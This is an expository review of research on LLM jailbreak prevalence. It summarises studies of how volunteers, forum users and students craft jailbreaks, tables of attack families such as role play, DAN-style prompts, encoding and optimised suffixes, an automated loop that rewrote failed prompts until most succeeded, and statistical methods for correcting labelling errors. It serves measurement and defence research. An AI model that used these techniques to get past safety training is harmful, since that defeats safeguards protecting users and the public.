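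### Watching people make them

A forum contains only what people chose to post. To see how people make jailbreaks, Yu and colleagues asked 92 volunteers to get GPT-3.5 to write a fake news story, which it refused to do when asked directly. Half the volunteers rated themselves as novices and half as more experienced. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts. Everyone could make as many attempts as they liked.

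Most of the novices (39 of 46) began by asking directly, which failed. Of the 46 more experienced volunteers, 41 imitated existing jailbreaks, often reusing their keywords or the names of the fictional AI systems in them. Novices came up with many of the same strategies on their own, and their prompts were more varied. Some novices got only refusals, but others succeeded without previous experience.

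ChatGPT's help made no statistically significant difference. Volunteers who used it asked it to suggest excuses, reword their drafts or make them more complicated. One volunteer let it write and revise whole prompts in response to the target model's answers, which is close to what PAIR does automatically. A jailbreak from this study could therefore come from a person, a person with an AI assistant, or an AI system supervised by a person.

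The researchers then automated the last step by having one language model repeatedly rewrite 766 failed prompts that the volunteers had written, while a second model rated the answers. Within 100 rounds, the first model had turned 729 of the prompts (95%) into versions that produced the fake news story.

Because all the volunteers had the same request, the study can't show whether their prompts would have worked for a different one. It does show how most single-use jailbreaks could be missing from a forum. The volunteers made hundreds of attempts at one request, and someone who did the same at home would have little reason to post any of them.

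### Conversations with chatbots

Chat logs include jailbreak attempts that users never meant to share. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) searched two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, for tricks that ordinary users had tried. From the single-message conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, they kept the 16,854 prompts that got a harmful answer from a small model with light safety training.

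The researchers read about 200 of these prompts and identified 35 tactics. They then had GPT-4 look for those tactics, and any new ones, in every prompt. It found 105,438 instances, which a program grouped by the similarity of their definitions into 5,688 distinct tactics. The researchers applied the same method to prompts from other sources, including the 666 jailbreaks in the first version of Shen and colleagues' collection.

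| Source | Prompts | Distinct tactics | Tactics per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | 16,854 | 5,688 | 6.3 |
| Jailbreaks shared online | 666 | 510 | 6.6 |
| PAIR | 400 | 162 | 4.6 |
| TAP | 398 | 149 | 4.7 |
| HH-RLHF, a public safety training dataset | 500 | 66 | 1.8 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that users' own jailbreaks are more diverse than those from existing automated methods. The totals for distinct tactics are weak evidence for this, because the chat logs supplied 42 times as many prompts as PAIR and 35 times as many tactics. The last column is a fairer comparison, and it suggests that prompts written by people combined more tactics than those by PAIR or TAP, and that jailbreaks shared online combined slightly more than those in chat logs.

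With six tactics per prompt, a tactic's share of prompts is weak evidence of what made them work. The filters also excluded attacks that failed on the small model and attacks that took several messages. The researchers didn't record whether each user had written the prompt or pasted it from a website, so the count can't show how much of this activity was reuse.

For *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025), Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian combined 2.2 million conversations from six collections, including the two that Jiang and colleagues used and two from red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON. The conversations predate 2025.

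The study defined jailbreaks by outcome because intent is hard to observe. An automatic tool scored the messages for toxicity. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if both the user's side and the model's scored above 0.5, and as a failed one if only the user's side did. By this rule, 36,288 conversations (1.6%) were successful jailbreaks and 73,941 (3.3%) were failed ones.

Unlike the usual definition, this one would include an insult that a chatbot returns in kind, but might exclude a polite and successful request for help with a weapon. Piet and colleagues' work suggests that the two definitions could produce very different counts. They read about 1,200 WildChat prompts that had drawn toxic output from a small model called Mistral, and found only 54 jailbreaks. They used other tools and a different model, so the proportion may not be the same in the larger collection.

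Creo and colleagues mainly asked whether jailbreaks are more complex than normal conversations. They compared measures such as length, variety of vocabulary and how predictable the text is to a language model. Of 36 comparisons, only three showed even a small difference. They take this as a sign that human ingenuity limits how sophisticated jailbreaks become.

If many users had pasted in optimised suffixes, one might expect jailbreaks to look much less predictable than ordinary text. The result is therefore consistent with such attacks being rare among ordinary users. But it can't be used to estimate their share, and a sample of mostly toxic conversation could look ordinary even if the real jailbreaks in it didn't.

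### A contest with a separate label for automatic attacks

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, ran a contest for 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome. Each student had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The nine tasks included getting the model to give harmful information or biased answers, or to reveal a secret word. The students produced 1,364 dialogues, mostly in Italian, and 185 (13.6%) succeeded.

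The researchers labelled the dialogues by hand, using a taxonomy that groups attacks into seven families by how they get past the safeguards. Each family contains several techniques, some with variants. For example, role play is a technique in the impersonation family, and imitating an unrestricted AI is a variant of role play. The table includes two extra labels, for direct requests and automatic attacks.

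| Family or label | How it works | Dialogues | Share | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | Gives the model a role, or places the request in a story or harmless-looking context | 696 | 51.0% | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | Sets other instructions against the safety rules, such as a ban on refusing | 624 | 45.7% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | Distracts the model with a long, complicated or fragmented task | 289 | 21.2% | 13.1% |
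| Persuasion | Uses arguments, authority, emotion or pressure | 250 | 18.3% | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | Leads the conversation astray with false premises, bad examples or gradual escalation | 198 | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| Encoding | Disguises the wording, for instance with a code or misspellings | 139 | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims special access, or tells the model its restrictions are off | 100 | 7.3% | 11.0% |
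| No technique | Asks directly | 110 | 8.1% | 6.4% |
| Automatic attacks | Relies on a text that an optimiser found earlier | 51 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

Most dialogues have more than one label, so the shares add up to 180% and the success rates don't isolate the effect of any one family. The rates also depend on the task. Students succeeded 48% of the time on the task of getting around an arbitrary restriction, so families they used more often there would look more effective.

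Giarrusso and colleagues treat automatic attacks as a separate dimension because the seven families describe how an attack works, while "automatic" describes how someone found it. The separation was also practical, because the students had too little time and computing power to run an optimiser and could use automatic attacks only by copying texts that earlier researchers had found to transfer between models.

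The 3.7% figure therefore measures how often students in this contest chose to paste in a published trigger. It doesn't indicate how common automated attacks are elsewhere. It also covers only automated attacks designed to be reusable, because a suffix that worked for only one request on one model would not have helped the students.

When an attack relied mainly on an optimised text, the researchers labelled it as automatic and did not assign it to a family. In practice, the label therefore replaces the mechanism label rather than recording the attack's origin separately. The boundary isn't entirely clear, because the encoding family has a technique that covers special words and phrases, including those that a program discovered.

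Automatic attacks had the highest success rate of any label, but with only 12 successes in 51 dialogues. With four fewer successes, they would have ranked below data poisoning. The hand-written DAN prompts succeeded in 7 of the 22 dialogues that used them (31.8%). Students who pasted in either a DAN prompt or an optimised suffix were reusing someone else's work, but only the suffix counts as automatic.

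Giarrusso and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5 could do the labelling. They gave it the taxonomy and 91 successful dialogues without the attacked model's final answer, and it found on average only 26% of the families that the human annotators had marked. It had to pick out the techniques that were about to succeed, which is harder than listing every trick in a prompt. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about counts based on a model's labels, such as the counts of tactics that GPT-4 found in chat logs.

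### Which attacks each source favours

None of these collections is a neutral sample of hand-made and automated attacks, because people had different reasons for producing them.

| Source | Attacks it favours | Attacks it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-sharing sites | Templates that other people can use, with their variants | One-off rewordings, and prompts that people keep private |
| Chat logs | Whatever users of a particular chatbot typed or pasted | Attacks on privately run models, and those that pass the researchers' filters unnoticed |
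| Contests | Manual work that fits the time limit and the tasks | Pipelines that need a lot of computing power |
| Research papers | New automated methods with measurable results | Simple or familiar tricks that nobody could publish as new |

Jailbreaks posted on sharing sites are good evidence that people write reusable attacks by hand. But people rarely post a rewording that helped with only one request, so these sites are poor evidence that most handmade attacks are reusable.

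The research literature has the opposite bias. Only three of the 17 attacks that Chu and colleagues compared were human-based. A count of published methods reflects where researchers have put their effort. It also gives a pipeline that can produce thousands of prompts the same weight as a method that nobody uses outside its own paper.

Chat logs come closest to showing what ordinary users do, but neither Jiang et al. nor Creo et al. labelled prompts by how people made them. This is often impossible to tell from the text alone.

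### The share of single-use jailbreaks

None of these researchers directly measured what share of jailbreaks were instance-specific. Piet and colleagues came closest, as a by-product of cleaning their data. They wanted only universal jailbreaks, meaning templates that would work with any harmful request, so they had to remove the rest.

The researchers started with prompts marked as jailbreaks in JailbreakHub, the public dataset that Shen and colleagues built. After removing duplicates, they had 2,674. They excluded 1,036 that a keyword search identified as single-purpose. Most of these were long role-play stories meant to produce sexually explicit text, with no place for a different request. Another search found 318 likely universal jailbreaks, and a manual check confirmed 223. The researchers then read the remaining 1,320 prompts and found 715 more universal jailbreaks.

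The totals are 938 universal jailbreaks, 1,036 prompts that look single-purpose, and 700 others. The last group includes jailbreaks for one specific use, harmful requests with no jailbreak, and harmless prompts. The single-purpose share of all jailbreaks depends on how one counts the second and third groups.

| Assumption | Single-purpose share |
|---|---|
| All 1,036 are jailbreaks, and none of the 700 others is | 52% |
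| All 1,036 and all 700 others are single-purpose jailbreaks | 65% |
| None of the 1,036 is a jailbreak, but all 700 others are single-purpose ones | 43% |
| None of the 1,036 is a jailbreak, and neither are the 700 others | 0% |

The figure in the last row is too low, because the researchers found some specific-use jailbreaks among the others. The first two rows count the explicit stories as jailbreaks. That is doubtful, because Piet and colleagues describe the stories as aimed at poorly aligned models, which might have answered without any trick. All 1,036 also came from FlowGPT, so the keyword group reflects the habits of one website's users.

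Piet and colleagues believe most jailbreaks in the wild are universal, but their figures neither establish nor refute this. They excluded more prompts as single-purpose than they confirmed as universal. However, a single popular template may be used thousands of times, and a count of distinct posts would miss that.

A "single-purpose" story may still work more than once. Someone posted each of these stories on a public website, presumably so that others could use it. Even if a story serves only one request, many people can reuse it, perhaps across several models.

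In the same work, Piet and colleagues built a monitor that could measure transferability more directly. It takes a prompt that received a harmful answer, separates the jailbreak from the request, and substitutes ten other harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm. If the model gives harmful answers for at least five kinds, the monitor labels the prompt a universal jailbreak. A single-purpose jailbreak usually fails because the model keeps giving the original answer instead of responding to the new request. Running this test on every jailbreak in a chat log could provide an estimate of how many were tied to one request.

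The estimate of single-use jailbreaks would probably be too high for automated attacks. The monitor recognised 95.9% of the effective jailbreaks in the researchers' own human-written dataset. Among general-purpose attacks that drew harmful answers, it recognised only 79% of those generated by GCG and 51% of those generated by AutoDAN, largely because it had trouble separating nonsensical text from the request. The rest would have counted as single-use even though the researchers had built them to work with any request.

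## Why prevalence figures are hard to compare

Prevalence is the share of attacks in a stated population that belong to a category. Two studies that would classify every prompt the same way can still report very different shares for role-play, because they count different things or divide by different totals. Labelling mistakes or an unusual source of attacks can also make the figures differ. Readers can remove some of these differences by recalculating the shares, but only if the researchers have published the counts behind their percentages.

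### What counts as one attack

Suppose a forum has 1,000 jailbreak posts. Of these, 600 copy the same role-play template, and the other 400 are all different and use no role-play. Role-play then makes up 60% of posts but only one of 401 distinct attacks, or about 0.25%. The 60% describes what someone browsing the forum will see, while the 0.25% is closer to a developer's view, since one fix might deal with all 600 copies.

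The share of distinct attacks also depends on how many posts the researchers collect. If they collect 2,000 posts and people's habits stay the same, 1,200 posts copy the template and the other 800 are all different. Role-play is still 60% of posts, but its share of distinct attacks has roughly halved, to one in 801.

Readers also cannot add up distinct counts from different sources. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports 2,526 distinct tactics in one collection of chat logs and 3,903 in another. The combined count is 5,688, not the sum of 6,429, because some tactics occur in both.

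Researchers also have to decide how similar two items must be to count as one. Shen and colleagues grouped the texts of prompts using a similarity threshold of 0.5 and got 131 clusters. *WildTeaming at Scale* grouped the definitions of tactics using a threshold of 0.75 and got 5,688. These are counts of different things, and other thresholds would have changed both.

A study can also count people. In the contest for master's students, Giarrusso and colleagues found that 36 of the 48 participants (75%) used "benign context framing", which presents a forbidden request as something like academic research. But the technique appeared on its own in only 51 of the 1,364 dialogues (3.7%).

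If researchers generate the prompts themselves, each type of attack's share of them reflects the study's design. In *The Art of the Jailbreak*, Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) made 114,000 prompts by combining each of 912 sets of tactics with each of 125 forbidden requests. Each set of tactics therefore has the same share of the prompts, however rarely people use it.

### What the share is a share of

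A category's share can be a percentage of all prompts, of jailbreak attempts, or of successful jailbreaks. The table shows an invented chat log with 10,000 prompts, including 1,000 jailbreak attempts, 140 of which succeed.

| Category | Attempts | Success rate | Successes | Share of all prompts | Share of attempts | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 600 | 5% | 30 | 6% | 60% | 21% |
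| Encoding | 300 | 20% | 60 | 3% | 30% | 43% |
| Optimised suffix | 100 | 50% | 50 | 1% | 10% | 36% |

Role-play is the most common category among attempts and the least common among successes. A reader who knows the success rates can convert one share into the other:

share of successes = share of attempts × category's success rate ÷ overall success rate

For role-play, this gives 60% × 5% ÷ 14%, or about 21%.

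The contest shows a milder version of the same effect. These are its four least common labels:

| Label | Share of all 1,364 dialogues | Share of the 185 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 10.2% | 7.0% |
| No technique | 8.1% | 3.8% |
| Privilege escalation | 7.3% | 5.9% |
| Automatic attacks | 3.7% | 6.5% |

Automatic attacks are the least common type among all dialogues but the second most common among the 185 successful ones. Among the successes, they outnumber privilege escalation by only one dialogue, so the order could easily have been different. Success also depends on the target model, and a different model would have produced a different set of successful dialogues.

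Researchers also disagree about whether a forbidden request made without any technique counts as a jailbreak attempt. The contest total includes 110 such dialogues. Excluding them would raise the share of impersonation and fiction from 51.0% to 55.5% without changing any labels.

Large public datasets can contain many harmful requests that use no jailbreak tactic. Hong and colleagues combined 48 sources into a dataset called JailbreakDB, with 445,752 prompts that they label as jailbreaks. Some of these are raw harmful requests, and a separate column marks the prompts that use an evasion tactic. A technique's share therefore depends on whether it is calculated from all the prompts labeled as jailbreaks or only from those marked as using a tactic. WildJailbreak, the training dataset that accompanies *WildTeaming at Scale*, has about 262,000 items, but only 82,728 (32%) are harmful requests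 disguised with jailbreak tactics. The others are direct requests or harmless prompts.

### Correcting for labelling mistakes

Anyone who sorts thousands of prompts into hand-made and automated will misclassify some. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reviews the correction that Rogan and Gladen proposed in 1978.

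It needs two numbers. For a study of automated attacks, *sensitivity* is the share of automated prompts that the labeller correctly marks as automated. *Specificity* is the share of all other prompts that the labeller correctly leaves unmarked. The observed share combines correct labels with false alarms:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

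true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a labeller with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 marks 12% of 1,000 prompts as automated, the true share is (0.12 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.02 ÷ 0.7, or about 3%. That is about 29 prompts. The labeller finds 23 of them, but also wrongly marks 97 of the other 971.

Only about 19% of the prompts marked as automated are actually automated. The standard name for this figure is the positive predictive value (*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*). It tends to be low for rare categories because there are so many other prompts that can be mislabeled as belonging to them.

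The correction fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the denominator is then zero. In that case, the labeller is equally likely to give a particular label to a hand-made prompt and to an automated one, so the labels carry no information about the true share. The correction can also give impossible answers. With the same error rates, an observed share of 7% would give a true share of −4%, and any observed share above 80% would give more than 100%. Chance can cause this in a small sample, but it may also mean that the assumed error rates are wrong.

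Error rates measured in one setting may not apply in another. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* calls for unbiased estimates of accuracy "for the given application". For example, someone who learned to recognise automated attacks from the nonsensical suffixes of 2023 might miss most of the fluent attacks that language models write now.

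Giarrusso and colleagues tested GPT-5 as a labeller, but their results don't provide enough information to correct a single attack family's share for labelling errors. That correction requires the family's own sensitivity and specificity. They measured recall (the same as sensitivity) and averaged it over all the families.

Even a valid correction makes the result less precise. In the example with 1,000 prompts, the observed 12% has a margin of error of about ±2.0 percentage points. The correction widens this to ±2.9 points if the error rates are known exactly, and to about ±8.7 points if they are estimated by checking 100 automated and 100 other prompts. In the second case, the true share could be between zero and about 11.5%.

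Edwards and colleagues found the same problem in real data on HIV among pregnant women in East Africa. The correction lowered the estimate from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arose because the study that measured the test's accuracy included only 32 people without HIV.

### When the error rates differ

Researchers now often use a language model as the labeller. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same formula to this case, estimating the error rates from items whose correct labels are known. Hand-labelling is expensive, so researchers may be tempted to measure the error rates once and use them for every group in a comparison.

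*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using the same correction for judge error on two models can distort a comparison between them. The paper measures the judge's quality with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 and is the denominator of the correction. In one set of simulations, when J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, a shared correction gave a less accurate comparison than the uncorrected labels. In a test with real biology questions, the shared correction produced high confidence that one model was less accurate than the other, when it was actually more accurate.

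The same thing could happen in a comparison of jailbreak sources. Suppose automated attacks make up 20% of the jailbreaks on a forum and 25% of those in a chat log. The labeller has a specificity of 0.9 on both, but its sensitivity is 0.9 on the forum and only 0.6 on the chat log, where the attacks are less familiar.

| | Forum | Chat log |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 20% | 25% |
| Observed share | 26% | 22.5% |
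| Corrected with the forum's error rates | 20% | 15.6% |
| Corrected with each source's own error rates | 20% | 25% |

With the forum's error rates, automated attacks seem more common on the forum, when in fact they are more common in the chat log.

Error rates can differ between categories too. Hossain and colleagues had six language models vote on which kind of cyberattack each request involved, and two human experts checked 300 of the prompts. Where the experts agreed with each other, the models' choice matched theirs 71.1% of the time. It matched 100% of the time for keylogging, which secretly records what someone types, and 0% for attacks through USB devices. These categories describe harms, and labels for techniques might be more or less reliable. But researchers can't use the overall accuracy of 71.1% to correct the share of any one category; they need a table of how often each true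 category receives each label.

### Sampling error and repeated entries

Perfect labels would still leave sampling error. Giarrusso and colleagues found impersonation and fiction in 696 dialogues, or 51.0%, which implies a total of about 1,365 (they report 1,364). If the dialogues were independent, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.51 × 0.49 ÷ 1,364) = 0.027

This gives ±2.7 percentage points, or an interval from about 48% to 54%.

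The dialogues aren't independent, because 48 students produced about 28 each. A student who likes role-play will probably use it repeatedly, so that student's later dialogues add less information than the first. Giarrusso and colleagues also count branches of a conversation separately, and two branches may begin with the same messages.

A standard formula estimates how many independent dialogues would contain the same information:

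effective number = dialogues ÷ (1 + (average per student − 1) × r)

Here *r* is the correlation between two dialogues by the same student. If *r* is 0, all 1,364 dialogues count as independent observations. If it is 0.1, the effective number is about 365 and the margin grows to ±5.1 points. If each student's choice never varied between dialogues, *r* would be 1, leaving only 48 independent observations and a margin of ±14 points. The formula assumes that every student contributes the same number of dialogues, so a few very active students would widen the margin further.

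Some contributors to online collections are prolific. In Shen and colleagues' data, 28 accounts kept sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days. They were 3.5% of the accounts that shared jailbreaks, but they posted an average of nine prompts each, or roughly 250 of the 1,405 prompts (18%).

Researchers can account for repeated entries by resampling whole groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs drawn from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. To calculate an interval, the researchers randomly redrew the 82 papers 10,000 times, keeping all the pairs from a paper together. Each time, they also varied the judge's sensitivity and specificity within their sampling error and applied the Rogan-Gladen correction. The interval was the middle 95% of the results. A jailbreak study could resample participants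 or accounts in the same way.

None of these intervals correct for an unrepresentative source. Suppose people make 10,000 jailbreaks, of which 3,000 are automated, and post 2% of the automated ones and 20% of the others on a forum. The forum then has 60 automated jailbreaks and 1,400 others. Researchers who collect all of them will report that 4.1% are automated, with a margin of about ±1 percentage point, when the true share is 30%. With a hundred times as many posts, the margin would shrink to ±0.1 points, but the estimate would still be 4.1%.

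Shen and colleagues found that about 90% of the jailbreaks on FlowGPT targeted GPT-3.5. They used this site because users are asked which model a prompt is for. More prompts from FlowGPT would make the figure more precise, but they wouldn't show which models people on Discord were attacking.

### How totals change when other researchers cite them

A paper that cites someone else's total can leave out the unit, even if the original report was careful. *The Art of the Jailbreak*, by Hossain and colleagues, reviews earlier collections, and several of its figures differ from what the original researchers counted.

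| Hossain and colleagues' description | What the original researchers counted |
|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues analysed "6k in-the-wild samples" | 6,387 prompts of all kinds, of which 666 were jailbreaks |
| Shen and colleagues contributed 46.8k prompt–response pairs | 46,800 test samples in the 2023 preprint; 107,250 in the later version |
| *WildTeaming at Scale* clustered "5.7k real jailbreaks" | 5,688 clusters of tactics, from 16,854 prompts |

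Both figures for Shen and colleagues match the 2023 preprint, but the reference list cites the larger 2024 version. "Samples" is not strictly wrong, but many readers of a review of jailbreak research will assume that all 6,000 were jailbreaks, which would be more than nine times the true number.

The description of *WildTeaming at Scale* is wrong, because a tactic is only one ingredient of a jailbreak. Hossain and colleagues describe the figure correctly in an appendix. The error distorts prevalence figures when someone uses the total as a denominator. If a tactic appeared in 1,000 of the 16,854 prompts, its share would be 5.9%, but dividing by 5,688 would give 17.6%.

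Large test sets can cause the same confusion. Shen and colleagues produced 107,250 samples by combining each of 55 jailbreak prompts with 390 questions and sending each combination five times. A reader who took the samples for separate jailbreaks would overstate the number of jailbreaks by a factor of 1,950.

Hossain and colleagues' total is also unclear. They give 114,000 in the abstract, but 114,912 and 115,037 elsewhere. The largest figure includes about 1,037 prompts from WildJailbreak, while 114,912 would be the total for 126 requests instead of 125. The differences are too small to affect most percentages, but anyone citing the dataset's size has to choose one of the three totals.

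### Mapping one scheme onto another

Researchers can compare shares from two classification schemes only after translating both into common categories. Giarrusso and colleagues help by listing which of their categories correspond to those in earlier schemes. The table uses their seven families as the common scheme for the 448 prompts that Yu and colleagues collected. Its first three rows follow from that list, and the last two from the definitions.

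| Yu and colleagues' category | Prompts | Family in the contest scheme | What the mapping loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual AI simulation | 218 | Impersonation and fiction | Whether the role is an AI system or a person |
| Role play | 141 | Impersonation and fiction | Whether the prompt relies on a persona or an imagined scenario |
| Disguised intent | 10 | Impersonation and fiction | Whether the pretext is research or a joke |
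| Structured response | 42 | Goal conflict or encoding | Nothing, but someone has to reread the prompts to divide them |
| Hybrid strategies | 37 | Any | Which techniques each prompt combines |

The first three categories contain 369 prompts, so impersonation and fiction account for at least 82% of the collection. If all the hybrid prompts also use pretence, the share is 91%. The corresponding share in the contest is 51.0%.

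Differences between the sources are a likely explanation for this gap. Yu and colleagues kept many variants of the same popular templates, while the students had tasks such as extracting a secret word, for which role-play is a less obvious choice. The labelling rules can't explain the gap, because Giarrusso and colleagues allowed several labels per dialogue. This can only raise a family's share, so a single-label rule would have left the gap the same or made it larger.

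Splitting a category is harder than merging several because it requires new information. Someone could divide the structured responses by rereading all 42 prompts. With 42,000 prompts, researchers would more likely label a random sample under both schemes and estimate what fraction belongs in each new category. If 60% of the sample belonged under goal conflict, they would assign 60% of the old category's share to that family. Like sensitivity and specificity, these fractions may not hold for another source.

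No mapping can recover something that neither scheme recorded, such as whether a language model helped someone write the prompt.

Papers can also credit categories to the wrong source. Giarrusso and colleagues attribute "attention shifting" to Yu and colleagues, but it seems to come from the three-part scheme that Liu and colleagues used for their 78 prompts. Anyone mapping the schemes should check the original definitions.

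### What a study should report

Readers can compare a share with another one if they have enough information to recalculate it. A study of prevalence should therefore report:

- where the attacks came from, the dates they cover, and every filter applied, including any model used to select prompts that worked
- what counts as one attack, how similar two texts must be to count as copies, and the totals before and after merging them
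- the number of attempts and successes in each category, with plain requests counted separately, and the model and judge that determined success
- the definition of each category, and every label for each attack, with the primary one marked
- the labeller's sensitivity and specificity for each category, measured on a sample from the same source
- how many people or accounts produced the attacks, and an interval that allows for repeated entries

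To compare groups, Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's J for each group and the difference between the values, with confidence intervals. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, the groups shouldn't share a correction. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that they can share one, especially when the sample is small.

Individual records are the most useful data researchers can publish, because others can then choose a different unit or denominator. JailbreakDB includes the text of each prompt, its source, and whether it uses an evasion tactic. Those columns don't identify the author or show whether the prompt worked. A random number for each author would let readers account for repeated entries without revealing names, although the authorship information may no longer exist for many of the 48 sources.
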